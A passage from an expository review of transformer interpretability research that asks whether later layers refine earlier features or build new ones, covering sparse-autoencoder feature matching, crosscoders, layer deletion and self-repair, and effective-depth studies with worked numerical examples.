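Regression is a favorable case because the task calls for an iterative solution and training rewards nothing else. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how larger models learn from a prompt. Researchers have disagreed about whether real language models learn in context by something like gradient descent. Fu and colleagues cite one study that found in-context learning similar to fine-tuning by gradient descent, and another that rejected the comparison.

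Newer theory has mostly extended the simplified case. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a linear transformer with L layers can perform L gradient steps from any starting point, using a separate matrix of step sizes for each layer. Like the earlier constructions, this result does not show what a model trained on ordinary text will learn.

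Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how language models use examples in a prompt. They gave each model four solved examples and then a new question, either from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with the answers A to D, or from a sentiment test with the answers "positive" and "negative". In the first half of the layers, the valid answers rose to the top ranks. Choosing among them took the remaining layers and did not go smoothly. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's leading answer kept switching, and on the sentiment test the model favored "positive" on average until the last layer.

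They confirmed the two phases without a lens. While the model answered an MMLU question, they replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a sentiment question. After a replacement in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. After a replacement in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid answers at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which was not a valid answer, ranked among the top predictions.

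The regression construction would behave differently, because its later layers do not repair a wrong value at the new token. A language model can apparently recover the right kind of answer from the rest of the prompt if enough layers remain. The experiment recorded only the kind of answer, not whether it was correct, so it does not show how much of the early estimate the later layers used.

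## Do features keep their identity across transformer layers?

A language model's prediction can improve from layer to layer even if each layer works with different features. Greff and colleagues' theory rules out such changes in features within a stage of an image network, because it requires each unit to represent the same feature before and after every block. Transformers have no stages, and their units rarely represent just one feature each, so the claim must be restated for transformers before anyone can test it on them.

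### Levels without boundaries

An image network's architecture marks where each stage begins and ends, so an experiment can contradict the theory that blocks within a stage refine the same features. The last block of ResNet18, for example, seems to replace its features although it lies inside a stage. A transformer's architecture doesn't mark stages, so if one of its layers did the same, a defender of the theory could reply that a new stage begins there.

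For a transformer, the theory could take at least three forms:

- All layers work on one level. Most features should then last from the first layer to the last.
- Levels change in place. Features should last through a run of layers, and many should change together where a new level begins.
- Features of several levels sit side by side in the same vector. Some may last through the whole model and others for a few layers, with no shared boundary.

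The side-by-side version seems the most plausible, since an induction circuit keeps a token's identity in the stream while adding "preceded by A". But this version predicts almost nothing about how long features last. Its only testable claim is that a feature becomes more accurate while it lasts.

### Directions instead of units

GPT-2 small has 768 entries in each hidden state, and researchers have listed 24,576 features for each of its layers. If even a tenth of these are real, many features must share entries, so a single entry can change for reasons unrelated to a given feature.

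Suppose a hidden state has two entries, or units. The direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for legal text, and (0.8, −0.6) stands for the past tense. A legal text in the present tense gives the state (0.6, 0.8). If a layer then adds the past tense, the state becomes (1.4, 0.2). The first unit has more than doubled and the second has fallen to a quarter, but reading the state along the legal direction gives 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, the same as before. Someone tracking individual units would see both change, even though the legal feature stayed the same.

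### Drift and transfer in Pythia

Directions can also change their meaning with depth. To look for this in Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how strongly each pair of entries in the hidden state varies together across tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between the matrices of different layers. Layer 4 introduces two dimensions with so much variance that they dominate the comparison. Without those two, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart, with no sign of a sharp boundary in the middle of the model.

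Covariance is an imperfect guide to feature identity. It changes when a feature doubles in strength, even if the feature keeps its direction. And if two unrelated features with equal variance swap directions, each direction then represents a different feature, but the covariance stays the same.

Belrose and colleagues also applied the tuned lens from one layer to the hidden states of another, and called the resulting increase in loss the transfer penalty. The penalty was generally low, especially between nearby layers, and was larger between layers whose hidden-state covariances were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and penalty was −0.78). Because a lens depends on particular directions, this is better evidence that directions relevant to the next token stay roughly in place over a few layers.

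The same measurement could serve as a rough test of refinement. If later layers improved the same features along the same directions, an early lens should predict better on a later layer, and the penalty would be negative. Belrose and colleagues instead describe a modest increase in perplexity when a lens is applied to a nearby layer, although each layer's own lens generally does better than the previous layer's. Their description covers transfer to both earlier and later layers, so perplexity may have fallen for some pairs. The test also puts the early lens at a disadvantage, because its learned constant approximates the average of all later updates, and a later hidden state already contains some of those. Refitting only the constant would make the test fairer.

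### Matching features between layers

To follow individual features, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a few active features:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The list f has thousands of entries, one per feature, and nearly all are zero for any given token. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the features form a dictionary. Most researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature 500 at one layer has no connection to feature 500 at the next, and they need a rule to match features across layers.

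Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and counted two features in adjacent layers as the same if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. One feature for panic lasted from layer 0 to layer 5 under this rule. A language model described it as "Terms related to panic and anxiety" at layer 0 and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4, so such descriptions can differ even when the activations are highly correlated.

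Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same GPT-2 small dictionaries but matched features by direction. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, about three times the average for random pairs.

| Model | Rule for a match | Features with a match in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Correlation of at least 0.95 | Under half at each layer, about 20% in later layers |
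| GPT-2 small | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 13% from layer 0, 84% from layer 1, 60–70% later |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 17% from layer 0, 48% from layer 1, over 95% later |

Whether features in GPT-2 small keep their identity therefore depends heavily on the matching rule. A correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict, but a cosine threshold of 0.3 allows a direction to turn by up to 73 degrees at every layer, so a feature could match each time and still end up far from its starting direction. With thousands of candidates, the best match will also be more similar than the average pair by chance alone.

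The break after layer 0 is the best candidate for a boundary between levels, and it appears in both models. Cho and colleagues attribute it to layer 0 recording which token is present, before attention brings in information from other positions. They also found that features for a single word persist more strongly than others, which is consistent with levels coexisting.

The high turnover that Balcells and colleagues found is surprising in a residual network, where anything a layer writes stays until another layer cancels it. They looked for the vanished features in the part of the next hidden state that its dictionary failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suggest the features may have split or merged. If so, the model may still hold the information, but with different features representing it in the new dictionary.

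In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) looked at longer spans in Gemma 2 2B. They paired the features of two layers one to one to minimize the total difference between the dictionaries' weights, then had a language model compare the descriptions of the features in each pair. For features from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but stayed substantial for about five layers, which is too short a span for all 26 layers of the model to share a single level of representation.

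Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, which differ in how many features they activate at once. The average number of active features ranges from 59 to 141 in the first five layers but only from 68 to 83 in the next twenty, so this explanation doesn't account for layers 5 to 9. They also suggest that early features may be harder to describe.

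They also skipped a layer and rebuilt its output by replacing each active feature with its partner from the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onward, this did little damage, but it worked no better than rebuilding the old hidden state from its own dictionary and passing that on. The successful replacement shows that the features were still usable one layer later, which would also be true if the skipped layer had not changed them.

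### Where a feature comes from

A layer can also add to a feature that is already present. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares each feature after a layer of Gemma 2 2B with its closest match in the hidden state before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. If only the match in the earlier hidden state was active, the layer had probably carried the feature over. If only a match in the attention or MLP output was active, the feature was probably new. If both kinds of match were active, the layer had probably processed an existing feature.

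The origins of features were uncertain up to about layer 5 and fairly stable from layer 6 to 15. From layer 16 onward, the share of features carried over rose, and after layer 18 the share coming only from the MLP fell. Laptev and colleagues infer that later layers create fewer new features. Removing a feature's closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing a random one of its five closest matches, so similarity of direction carries some causal information.

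Processed features are the natural place to look for refinement, but an MLP that writes along an existing direction may only strengthen the feature, whether or not the feature applies to the input.

Matching by direction also misses features that depend on a combination of earlier features. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M. They searched for cases in which a feature in the stream and a feature in the MLP's output jointly predicted a feature after the layer. They then removed the MLP feature and kept the 38,125 combinations where the predicted feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0 percent of these, neither of the two contributing features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the predicted feature. A less complete test on Gemma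 3 4B gave 53.6 percent.

These percentages count combinations, and one resulting feature can appear in many of them. The search also favored pairs of features that predicted more together than each did separately, which is where simple matching should fail. The result therefore doesn't mean that 88 percent of features are new, but it does show that a feature without a close match may still depend on what was in the stream before.

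### One dictionary for several layers

Researchers can avoid matching features between layers by training one dictionary on all layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues did this for several models, mainly from the Pythia family, in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). They treated each layer's hidden state as a separate example, so a feature has the same direction at every layer by definition. Lawson and colleagues expected features to become active at some layer and stay active.

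Lawson and colleagues found that most features were active at many layers over the whole dataset but at only one layer for a given token. For example, a feature might be active at layer 2 for some tokens and at layer 10 for others, so its layer varies widely overall but not at all for any one token. They measured the variance for one token at about 1 to 10 percent of a feature's overall variance. It would be 100 percent if the feature switched on at layer 4 and stayed equally active to the end for every token.

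This is strong evidence against the idea that most features remain active in a fixed direction, but a feature can become inactive in the dictionary without leaving the residual stream. The dictionary kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature could drop out because others grew stronger. Its direction could also drift. Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to translate every layer into the final layer's coordinates, which increased the spread for single tokens but left the overall results similar.

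A crosscoder allows a feature's direction to change between layers. It reads several layers together and computes one activation per feature, which it uses to reconstruct every layer, with a separate direction for each. Features in different layers therefore count as the same if they are active on the same data. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, some abruptly and many gradually. Their directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but still changed substantially across the layers where the features were strong.

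Preliminary results suggest a reason for the drift. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the hidden state before an MLP with the MLP's output, the features fell into three clear groups: those found only before, those found only after, and those found in both. The new features were often more abstract. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness, while its input features responded to particular words such as "special". The shared features often pointed in quite different directions before and after, so the MLP seems to copy many features into new directions without improving, replacing or otherwise changing them.

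Using a separate dictionary for each layer can make a model look more complex than it is. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features combine into a third and all three persist across layers. The separate dictionaries contain 13 features in total, where a crosscoder would ideally contain three. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives a similar reason for using cross-layer transcoders, which let a feature from an early layer account directly for the output of later MLPs.

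Crosscoders have the opposite weakness and can make features look more widespread than the evidence warrants. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers and hid one layer at a time to measure how much each feature's activation changed. Each feature's score was the sum of these changes divided by the largest one, so changes of 80, 40 and 40 percent give 2, and equal dependence on all eight layers gives 8. The average for Pythia-410M was about 2, but a similar score based on how strongly each feature contributed to reconstructing the layers was above 7.

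However, a crosscoder can detect a feature from a single layer, so a low score doesn't show that the other layers lack it. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the score by linking the weights for different layers and randomly hiding layers during training. The information must therefore have been available in more layers than the standard crosscoder used.

### Persistence without improvement

A skip connection can carry a feature through fifty layers without making it more accurate. Suppose a feature represents whether a text is about a court case, and people have labeled four texts, the first two as about court cases and the last two as not. A layer could leave the feature's values unchanged, double them, or bring them closer to the labels.

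| Values after the layer | Text 1 (court) | Text 2 (court) | Text 3 (other) | Text 4 (other) | Correlation with old values | Correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Doubled | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Refined | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Only the last row shows refinement. If the direction stays the same, matching by direction accepts all three rows. The 0.95 rule accepts the first two but rejects the refined feature, and would count it as one feature disappearing and another appearing. Some of the turnover in GPT-2 small could therefore be refinement. A crosscoder cannot detect improvement either, because it gives each feature a single activation for all layers.

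Some of the changes that Balcells and colleagues found look like improvement. Two features at layer 1 responded to different uses of "currently" and similar expressions, and a feature at layer 2 for the word "currently" was almost always active when either of them was. If the target is the word itself, the later feature detects cases that each earlier one missed. In another example, a feature for "evidence" in several contexts led to a later, narrower one for evidence in court. We could call the later feature a better estimate only if we knew that court evidence was also the earlier feature's target.

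As with fur in an image network, testing whether a feature is refined requires labels from outside the model. In a transformer, researchers would also have to track the feature's direction through the layers, correcting for drift without using the labels, and then check whether its correlation with the labels rises. Training a new classifier at each layer would not work, because each one could pick up a different feature. Balef and colleagues came close to this test by moving classifiers between layers, but to show refinement, a classifier would have to work better on later layers than on the layer it was trained on.

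Lawson and colleagues' dictionary would suit this test because it records a separate activation for the same direction at every layer. Its version with the tuned lens also corrects for some of the drift without using labels. The test would be limited to features that stay active for several layers, because persistence is low for single tokens.

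## Do later transformer layers build on what earlier ones computed?

Researchers can test whether layers depend on one another, without identifying any features, by removing or moving a layer in a trained model and recording the effect on the others. If layers only refine an estimate, later ones should work nearly as well without any particular earlier one, but if layers compose features, some later ones should fail when the features they build on are missing.

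### Deleting and reordering layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, repeating an experiment that Veit and colleagues had run on image networks. The first layer was crucial, but deleting any other barely raised the model's perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared deleting a layer with swapping it with its neighbor, mainly in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, and in the middle of the network swapping did less harm than deleting. But deleting or moving the first layer left the models with almost no preference between tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so removing it gives every later layer an unfamiliar input.

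Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They left the layers at both ends alone and altered a block of middle layers, without any retraining. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

1. running the middle layers side by side on the same input, averaging their outputs, and doing this three times in a row
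2. running them in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them side by side once
5. skipping them
6. replacing each of them with a copy of the central layer

Running the middle layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them, so they still contributed something useful. When the middle layers run once in parallel, none of them receives another's output, so any benefit over skipping them cannot come from these layers building on each other.

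Sun and colleagues suggest that repeating the step that runs layers side by side helps because some layers can contribute only after others have made their updates. A simpler explanation is that averaging the outputs of ten layers shrinks their combined update to a tenth of its normal size, so about ten repetitions would restore it. This fits the paper's finding that the best number of repetitions is roughly proportional to the number of layers.

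The copies failed, which shows that the middle layers are not interchangeable, even though they can evidently use one another's output. Greff and colleagues' theory allows for this, since each block may make its own kind of correction.

Mathematics is the main exception to this robustness. Scores on GSM8K, the school math test, fell steeply under most of these changes. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that deleting or inserting layers reduced accuracy to zero on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test. Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning depends more on layer order than other tasks do. Length may also matter, because one wrong number can spoil a long solution. If each token of a 100-token solution independently has a 95 percent chance of staying correct, the whole solution stays correct only 0.6 percent of the time. But scores on ARC, a multiple-choice science test,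 also fell steeply in Sun and colleagues' experiments, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

### How later layers make up for a deletion

Deleting a layer may do little damage because the layer contributed little, or because later layers made up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguished these cases by measuring two effects. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top token. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and rerun all later layers.

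In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement should also disrupt later layers. Disabling attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this self-repair was strongest, the two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model had never trained with randomly missing parts, so self-repair was not a learned defense against them.

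Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed layer, makes it harder to infer that layers are redundant from a model's tolerance of their removal. Suppose three layers move a number from 0 toward 1. Layers that correct the current estimate each cover half the remaining distance, while independent layers each add 0.3 regardless of their input.

| Kind of layer | Normal updates | Final value | Updates without the first layer | Final value |
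|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Independent | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 |

When the first layer is deleted, the correcting layers recover three quarters of the 0.5 it contributed, but only because their updates depend on what it did. Deletion therefore does less damage to the network whose layers depend more on one another. Balef and colleagues cite self-repair as support for iterative inference, and we would expect correcting layers to produce it.

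Some self-repair comes from the final normalization rather than from later layers responding. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models running on ordinary text. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalization scales up what remains. If the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the normalization enlarges the remainder by 2 percent, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Self-repair also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

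The researchers found evidence both for and against refinement. Some heads that copy a name into the answer have backups in later layers, which take over when the first heads are missing. When the researchers added a head's own output to its input in advance, some heads contributed less, as a correcting layer would, but others contributed more. Later layers did not seem to compensate for missing previous-token heads or induction heads. This observation is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if later layers need an intermediate result that no other head supplies.

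Layers can also respond to one another when no part of the network has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighboring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reversed the previous layer's update, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine between such updates was about −0.2. When the researchers enlarged one layer's update, the next layer's update opposed it more strongly, so the second layer was responding to the first.

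The reversal was selective, with the next layer cancelling a change completely along some directions and increasing it by about half along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, the candidates for "202" might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation directly. This process would resemble refinement in that later layers remove errors, but the negative cosines are evidence against simple averaging, which predicts that updates agree. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

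### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured how deleting a layer changes what later layers compute, as well as the final answer. They ran most of their experiments on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using only 10 problems from GSM8K.

They first compared the length of each update with the length of the residual stream. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the stream gets longer with depth and training penalizes the large weights that later layers would need to keep the ratio steady. But the stream's gradual growth does not explain a sudden drop.

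They then measured the cosine between each update and the residual stream. They interpreted a cosine near zero as the layer writing new content, a negative cosine as erasing existing content, and a positive cosine as strengthening it. The cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for the next few layers, and largely negative for the rest of the first half of the network. Near the middle, it switched sharply to positive.

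Csordás and colleagues caution that features in a transformer probably overlap, so the interpretation may not carry over exactly, and that the cosine misses new features when a layer also strengthens or erases old ones. Suppose the residual stream is (4, 0) and a layer adds (1, 3). The cosine is 0.32, which would be read as strengthening, but 90 percent of the update's squared length comes from the second entry, which is new. The positive cosines in the second half therefore do not rule out new features there.

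Experiments that skip layers provide stronger evidence. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its normal length. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, since a model might use some layers only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's output about as much.

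In another version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few near the top. The architecture guarantees some decline with depth, because later tokens can use a layer's output at earlier tokens only through attention in higher layers, and the last layer has none above it. But the architecture doesn't require the effect to nearly vanish halfway up. Logit lens predictions began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth.

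In the first half of the network, later layers respond to earlier layers' updates. This response could be composition or correction, since a correcting layer also changes its update when an earlier one is missing. Csordás and colleagues also subtracted one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. A few pairs of layers, some of them far apart, had strong effects on later tokens, as the two layers of an induction circuit would.

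The second half of Llama is harder to classify. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers iteratively refine the probability distribution for the current token. The distribution does get closer to the final one, but removing one of these layers hardly changes the updates of later ones, so "iterative" is a poor description. In the three-layer example, removing the first layer doubles the later updates in the correcting network but doesn't change them in the independent network. The second half of Llama looks more like the independent network, where each layer adds its own contribution, as the averaging account and the ensemble view predict.

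This seems to conflict with the results of McGrath and colleagues, who found strong self-repair as late as layer 23 of 32. But the two studies used different models, and McGrath and colleagues tracked the score of one token, while Csordás and colleagues tracked the whole update. A shift of 1 in the direction of the top token changes an update of length 10 by only 10 percent, but it may be enough to restore the token's score.

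Not all models divide into the same two halves. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently of one another. From about layer 40, the model began to combine information from earlier tokens, mostly in a single layer. Csordás and colleagues describe this model as using all its layers.

### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

If extra layers allow new kinds of computation, a deep model should contain hidden states that a shallow model's states cannot predict. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's.

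Maps from a small model's states to a large model's worked best between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted the states halfway up the large one. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

This is evidence against the idea that a deep model first repeats the shallow model's work and then uses its remaining layers to do something new. It is weaker evidence that the deep model computes nothing new, because even the best map can miss part of the deep model's state, and new features could be spread evenly through the network. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. Extra depth does seem useful, since among 132 models the deeper ones scored higher on a set of standard tests, even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for width.

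### Harder problems and deeper computation

A model that solves a problem in steps has to carry out each step in a later layer than the step it depends on, so harder problems should use more layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an average state that held no information about the problem. In an arithmetic example, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, and the numbers needed for later steps stopped mattering no later than the others. The result for a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, was less clear.

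They also calculated a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on the processing of later tokens, so $d$ is higher when later layers have larger effects. $d$ did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of hops (facts to combine) on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The tests used 20 examples for each difficulty level and each number of hops.

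The depth score could easily miss an extra step. Suppose the first 40 layers each have an effect of 1 and the rest have none, which gives a score of 20.5. If a harder question adds a step with the same effect at layer 45, the score rises only to 21.1. Twenty varied examples may not be enough to detect a difference this small.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applied these methods to Qwen 2.5 models and added numerical measures of where refinement begins. One is the layer where the cosine between the layer's update and the residual stream turns positive. Another is the first layer where the logit lens's top five tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 30 percent. The table gives both as a percentage of the network's depth for the instruction-tuned models. HellaSwag tests common sense, and AIME is a mathematics contest for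 high school students.

| Model | Layers | Cosine, HellaSwag | Cosine, GSM8K | Cosine, AIME | Top-five overlap, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 71% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 64% | 75% | 68% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 69% | 65% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 69% | 95% |

By the cosine measure, none of the four models used more depth on AIME than on the much easier GSM8K. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more depth either, so Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better results to the longer text. These findings support Csordás and colleagues, but the cosine and overlap measures give different estimates of how much of the network is left for refinement: about 30 percent and 4 percent, respectively, for the 14B model on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, a third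 measure put the boundary at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME and layer 1 on GSM8K.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* points out that both studies average over all the tokens in an answer. Many of these tokens are routine. If 5 in 100 need ten extra layers, the average rises by only half a layer. A model that writes out its working also needs less depth for each token.

The number of hops in a question can also differ from the number of steps a model performs. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes models trained on chains of up to 40 relations that also did well on chains of 80. Replacing their hidden states one at a time showed that the answer depended mostly on the end of the chain, because the models had learned a shortcut.

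Even two hops can be difficult without a shortcut. In one test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model must use the statement that two people were born in the same year to work out whose birth year to retrieve. Most models did little better than guessing, and the ability had barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. If a model does not perform the extra hops internally, there is no reason to expect its depth score to rise.

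Language models do sometimes compose intermediate answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, computed "Texas" as an intermediate step toward "Austin". This rules out the strongest reading of Csordás and colleagues' result, that models never do this. It is consistent with their measurements, because a circuit of two or three steps fits easily into the first half of a network and would hardly change an average over whole layers.

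Csordás and colleagues accept that known circuits combine simple operations across layers, but say they know of no evidence for a more flexible kind of composition, in which a model sometimes outputs a mechanism's result as its answer and sometimes passes it to another complex mechanism. The Texas features would be an example if they also produce the answer when a question asks only for the state.

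The architecture does not seem to prevent deeper computation. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of the calculation used later layers, and the effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers. By contrast, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic changed little beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer. General pretraining may lead to a pattern of layer use that is hard to change afterwards.

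### Why easier tokens settle earlier

Other experiments do find a link between depth and difficulty. Under the tuned lens, common words and the later tokens of a name reach the top rank in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues also measured prediction depth, the number of layers after which the lens's top prediction stops changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to each question settled. On all 11 tasks they report, questions that took longer to learn also tended to have greater prediction depth, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

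A prediction can settle earlier in an easy case than in a hard one even if each layer contributes the same amount in both. Suppose each of four layers raises the correct token's score by 1 relative to its closest rival, and the rival starts further ahead in the hard case, so the correct token needs more layers to overtake it.

| Case | Lead at the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
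|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Hard | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The prediction settles after layer 1 in the easy case and after layer 3 in the hard one. But every layer makes the same update in both cases, and skipping any layer lowers the correct token's score by 1 point. The two cases would therefore have the same depth score, even though their prediction depths would differ by two layers. This means Belrose and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues.

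Neither measure counts dependent steps. A prediction can settle late because many layers each add a little evidence, and a short chain of dependent steps can finish early. To count the steps, researchers must change an intermediate result and check whether the later steps change too, as they did when they replaced Texas with California.
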